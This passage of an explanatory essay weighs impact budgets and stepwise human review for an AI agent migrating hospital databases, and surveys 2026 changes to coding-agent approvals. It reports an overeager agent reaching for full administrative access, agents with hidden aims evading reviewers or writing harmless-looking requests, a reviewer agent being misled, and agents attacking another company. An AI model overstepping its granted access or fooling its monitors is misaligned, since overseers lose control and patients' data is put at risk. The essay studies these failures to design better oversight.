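Checkpoints also shorten the time a mistake stays in place. A commenter on Turner's 2018 design pointed out that an AUP agent tends to preserve its errors, because its baseline keeps updating and soon includes them. Turner replied that an agent whose model of the world was wrong once would probably get the repair wrong too, so it should do nothing and let people clean up. The commenter answered that people might take a while to notice. At the hospital, a review after every five databases limits how much people would have to clean up.

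An agent indifferent to side effects does its task and ignores everything else. Among current agents, overeager ones come closest to this. When an employee at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control, but an automatic check blocked the action. The role would have provided the access, so a reviewer who checked only whether the access worked would have found nothing wrong.

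The indifferent agent neither hides nor reports its side effects, so reviewers see only the effects somebody has measured. An impact penalty should help a great deal, because it gives the agent a reason to choose the narrower role. Refusals may work less well than with an agent that makes honest mistakes. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI warn that an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle.

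An agent that hides its aim is much harder to deal with, because it can look for harm that fails the test. It could pick effects that appear after the review or that nobody on the staff measures. Every review also gives it information about what the reviewers check. Trębacz and colleagues say that their own system, in which a second AI reviews risky actions, does not protect against a scheming model. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage with actions that need no approval.

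| Agent | Does harm show in time? | Do reviewers recognize it? | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes honest mistakes | Usually, if old copies last long enough | Often, with good checks | Frequent checkpoints and easy reversal |
| Indifferent to side effects | Only if someone measures the effect | Sometimes | An impact penalty and wider measurement |
| Hides its own aim | Only if it miscalculates | Rarely | A meter outside the agent, a lifetime cap and few permissions |

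The hospital won't know which kind of agent it has. A long run of successful steps is good evidence against frequent honest mistakes, but an agent with a hidden aim would produce the same record while it waited for a better opportunity. The staff should not relax the outside meter just because the first 20 reviews went well.

### When small bad things add up

Turner didn't expect impact measures to give an agent good goals. With a safe measure, he wrote, people could have very intelligent unaligned agents that do "small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things". This is a large improvement for a single step, but over 40 steps the benefit depends on what kind of small bad things the agent does.

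Suppose the agent does 1 unit of harm in every step. If half of the existing harm disappears with each new step, the total never reaches 2 units, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … approaches 2. A cluttered network folder that someone regularly empties might behave like this. If none of the harm disappears, as with patients' names copied to an outside server or lost backups that nobody replaces, the total reaches 40 units after 40 steps.

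Some harms grow faster than the number of steps. If the agent leaks one file per step, and an outsider can learn something new by comparing any two files, 40 files allow 780 comparisons (40 × 39 / 2). Access rights can combine too. Permission to reset passwords and permission to read the administrators' email may each be fairly harmless, but together they could give the agent control of every account.

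Turner hoped that a good measure would keep several low-impact agents from having a combined effect larger than the sum of their budgets. That would rule out the faster growth, but it would still allow 40 units from 40 steps. If AUP also keeps the agent from gaining power, people can still switch it off after any number of small harms, as long as they notice them.

The computer scientist Wei Dai drew a stricter conclusion from the same point. AUP seems to aim at preventing catastrophic side effects but not lesser ones. He thought an AI with no other protection would be unsuitable for ordinary goals, such as inventing a better widget, and that people would have to reserve it for work that reduces the risk of human extinction, where lesser harms are worth accepting. A hospital migration is an ordinary goal, so by this standard the impact budget can't replace the normal checks on patients' data,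 even if it works as intended.

### What the reviews cost

With a budget of 5 units, the hospital needs 40 reviews, including the final one. Each review takes two working days, for a total of 80. With a budget of 20 units, the hospital needs only 10 reviews, which take 20 working days.

| Budget per step | Steps | Working days of review | Chances to refuse the next step | Databases moved before anyone looks |
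|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 40 | 80 | 39 | 5 |
| 10 units | 20 | 40 | 19 | 10 |
| 20 units | 10 | 20 | 9 | 20 |
| 50 units | 4 | 8 | 3 | 50 |

In every row, the days of review multiplied by the number of databases moved before each review equals 400, so halving the review time doubles the number of databases that one undetected fault can reach.

Raising the budget from 5 units to 20 saves 60 working days, or 12 weeks, but removes 30 of the 39 chances to refuse the next step. The reviewers would also have to check four times as many databases in the same two days. Suppose the agent has a fault from the start that affects every database it works on, and each review has an independent 50% chance of revealing it. The staff would need two reviews on average to find the fault, and by then it would have affected about 10 databases with the small budget and about 40 with the large one.

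The loss may be greater if the agent is hiding something. If each review had an independent 5% chance of exposing it, 40 reviews would expose it 87% of the time and 10 reviews only 40% of the time. This probably overstates the advantage of the small budget, since an agent that knows the checklist can evade the same check in 40 reviews as easily as in 10. Changing the checks unpredictably would make the assumption of independence more realistic.

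Whether the small budget is worth 60 days of delay depends on what the databases hold. If there is a 5% chance of the fault that affects everything, the small budget saves 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 databases on average, which works out to 40 days of delay for each database saved. That would be absurd for old invoices, but it might be reasonable for allergy records, where a wrong entry can kill someone. The delay can also do harm, for instance if the old system often crashes and the wards have to wait three months longer for the new one.

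The hospital could use different budgets for different kinds of database. If 50 of the databases hold clinical records and 150 hold archives, it could move the clinical ones 5 at a time and the archives 20 at a time. That would take 10 reviews for the clinical databases and 8 for the archives, or 36 working days in total. The clinical records would keep the protection of the small budget, and the staff would save 44 days.

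Human oversight is often the most expensive part of such a system. The Business Times cites a McKinsey estimate for a bank's AI customer-service agent, in which oversight made up 70% to 75% of variable running costs and the model's tokens made up 20% to 25%. One bank's figures don't apply to a hospital, but they help explain why managers would want fewer reviews.

### The objection from competition and poor understanding

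Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the whole approach in a comment on one of Turner's early posts. He expects people to want AI for large tasks, such as enforcing agreements between countries or improving institutions. In the bad future he considers most likely, powerful AI makes the world change faster and faster, and people understand less and less of what is happening. They can't pause for long because they don't believe everyone else will wait. He argued that a catastrophe in this future would not be caused by an AI having a large impact when people wanted a small one.

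He also doubted that terrible outcomes involve more impact than good ones. An AI that helped governments enforce a treaty could change the world as much as one that helped somebody break it, and an impact budget would slow both.

The hospital example shows how his scenario might get past every checkpoint. Suppose 100 hospitals each move their records to the same supplier's system, with careful reviews and modest impact budgets. Each hospital then lays off the technicians who could run its old system. No reviewer finds anything alarming in any single project, but after a few years nobody in the region can run a hospital without that supplier. A lifetime cap on each project wouldn't prevent this, because the dependence builds up across 100 projects.

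Turner answered that each low-impact agent would change the world only to a limited extent, and that limits on impact could help slow the situation down. He also thought such limits might let people build useful oracles, AI systems that answer technical questions, and use them to work out how to give AI better goals. He conceded that using such oracles would not seem to be low impact.

His first answer is right about part of the problem. Delay is useful in Christiano's scenario if people spend it on understanding what has changed. But a budget can't make them do that, and if only one hospital or company slows down, the world around it keeps changing. Christiano thought low impact would be most useful if everybody had the technology to transform the world, had agreed not to use it, and mainly feared doing so by accident. He considered that quite unlikely, though perhaps the best hope for someone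 very pessimistic about the alternatives.

Turner later listed his own reasons for pessimism, prominently including competition. An impact measure takes time to implement and needs extra computation, and starting with a tiny budget and raising it slowly takes longer still. A developer in a hurry could avoid all of this by skipping the measure. Turner wrote that if people know how to build powerful AI but not how to give it good goals, the first person to set the limit too high or drop it entirely "ends the game".

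Suppose ten such developers each have a 98% chance of keeping their limits in any given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten keep them for ten years is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. This matters only where one developer's failure would be a disaster for everyone. If one hospital drops its checkpoints, for example, patients at other hospitals are no less safe.

AUP would discourage a low-impact agent from protecting the world from the careless developers, because stopping their dangerous AI takes a lot of power and AUP penalizes an agent for gaining power, whether its intentions are good or bad. Turner thought it made little sense to speak of a "low-impact singleton". A singleton is a single agent or organization with enough power to control the world's future.

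Stepwise approval lets people grant an agent power a little at a time, and after enough renewals the agent could become able to stop every dangerous rival. It would then presumably also be able to ignore the reviewers at the next checkpoint, so they could no longer stop it just as the stakes became highest. Dividing the task among many agents, with people holding the combined power, avoids that problem. But those people would have more power than anyone has had before, and an impact measure for AI agents would not restrain them.

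Turner himself was not very excited about using impact measures to control advanced AI. He valued the research mostly because it reduced confusion about impact and power.

### How developers changed approvals in 2026

Coding agents give the best evidence of what happens to approvals under commercial pressure. Anthropic reports that in the longest Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth across new model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

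Many users had already loosened the approval requirements. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

The companies then automated the approvals. On 24 March, Anthropic released a research preview of a mode that replaces approval prompts with automatic checks (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It made the mode available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. From 14 August the mode was the default for new sessions on several paid plans, though large organizations still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

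OpenAI made a similar change in April to Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues describe a reviewer agent that decides whether to allow actions outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex may work freely. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and the reviewer checks the other 720. It approves 713 and refuses 7. Codex finds a safer method after 4 of the refusals and asks a person about the other 3. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. Inside OpenAI, most use of Codex's desktop version was soon in the new mode.

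Both companies have reasons besides safety to remove interruptions. Anthropic reports that teams using the automatic mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes, though they may differ from other teams in many ways. It also presents evidence that the automatic checks are safer than manual approval. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in the automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they did.

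The automatic checks are far from perfect. An early version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of a small set of 52 real overeager actions, and Anthropic admitted that switching to it would arguably be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. In OpenAI's tests on artificial examples, the reviewer agent caught 90.3% of overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

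An automatic check has a large advantage over a review at the end of a step because it runs before the action and can prevent irreversible harm. But a check on single actions can miss harm that builds up over many of them, and it doesn't assess whether the project should continue. The hospital could use automatic checks for individual commands and have its staff review only the checkpoints, which would give them fewer decisions and more time for each.

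Some companies have ended up with a similar arrangement, but without an impact budget. According to Anthropic, agents at the self-driving company Nuro work overnight in the automatic mode and return finished code changes for people to review in the morning. The step ends when the work is finished, however much the agent has changed. As with the hospital's larger budget, people review less often and have more to check each time.

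Competition didn't prevent every stop. In August 2026, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company said it had slowed scaling and paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the company's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyber abilities. Both were visible and hard to dispute. The gradual loss of understanding that Christiano described might never produce an event that makes a company stop.
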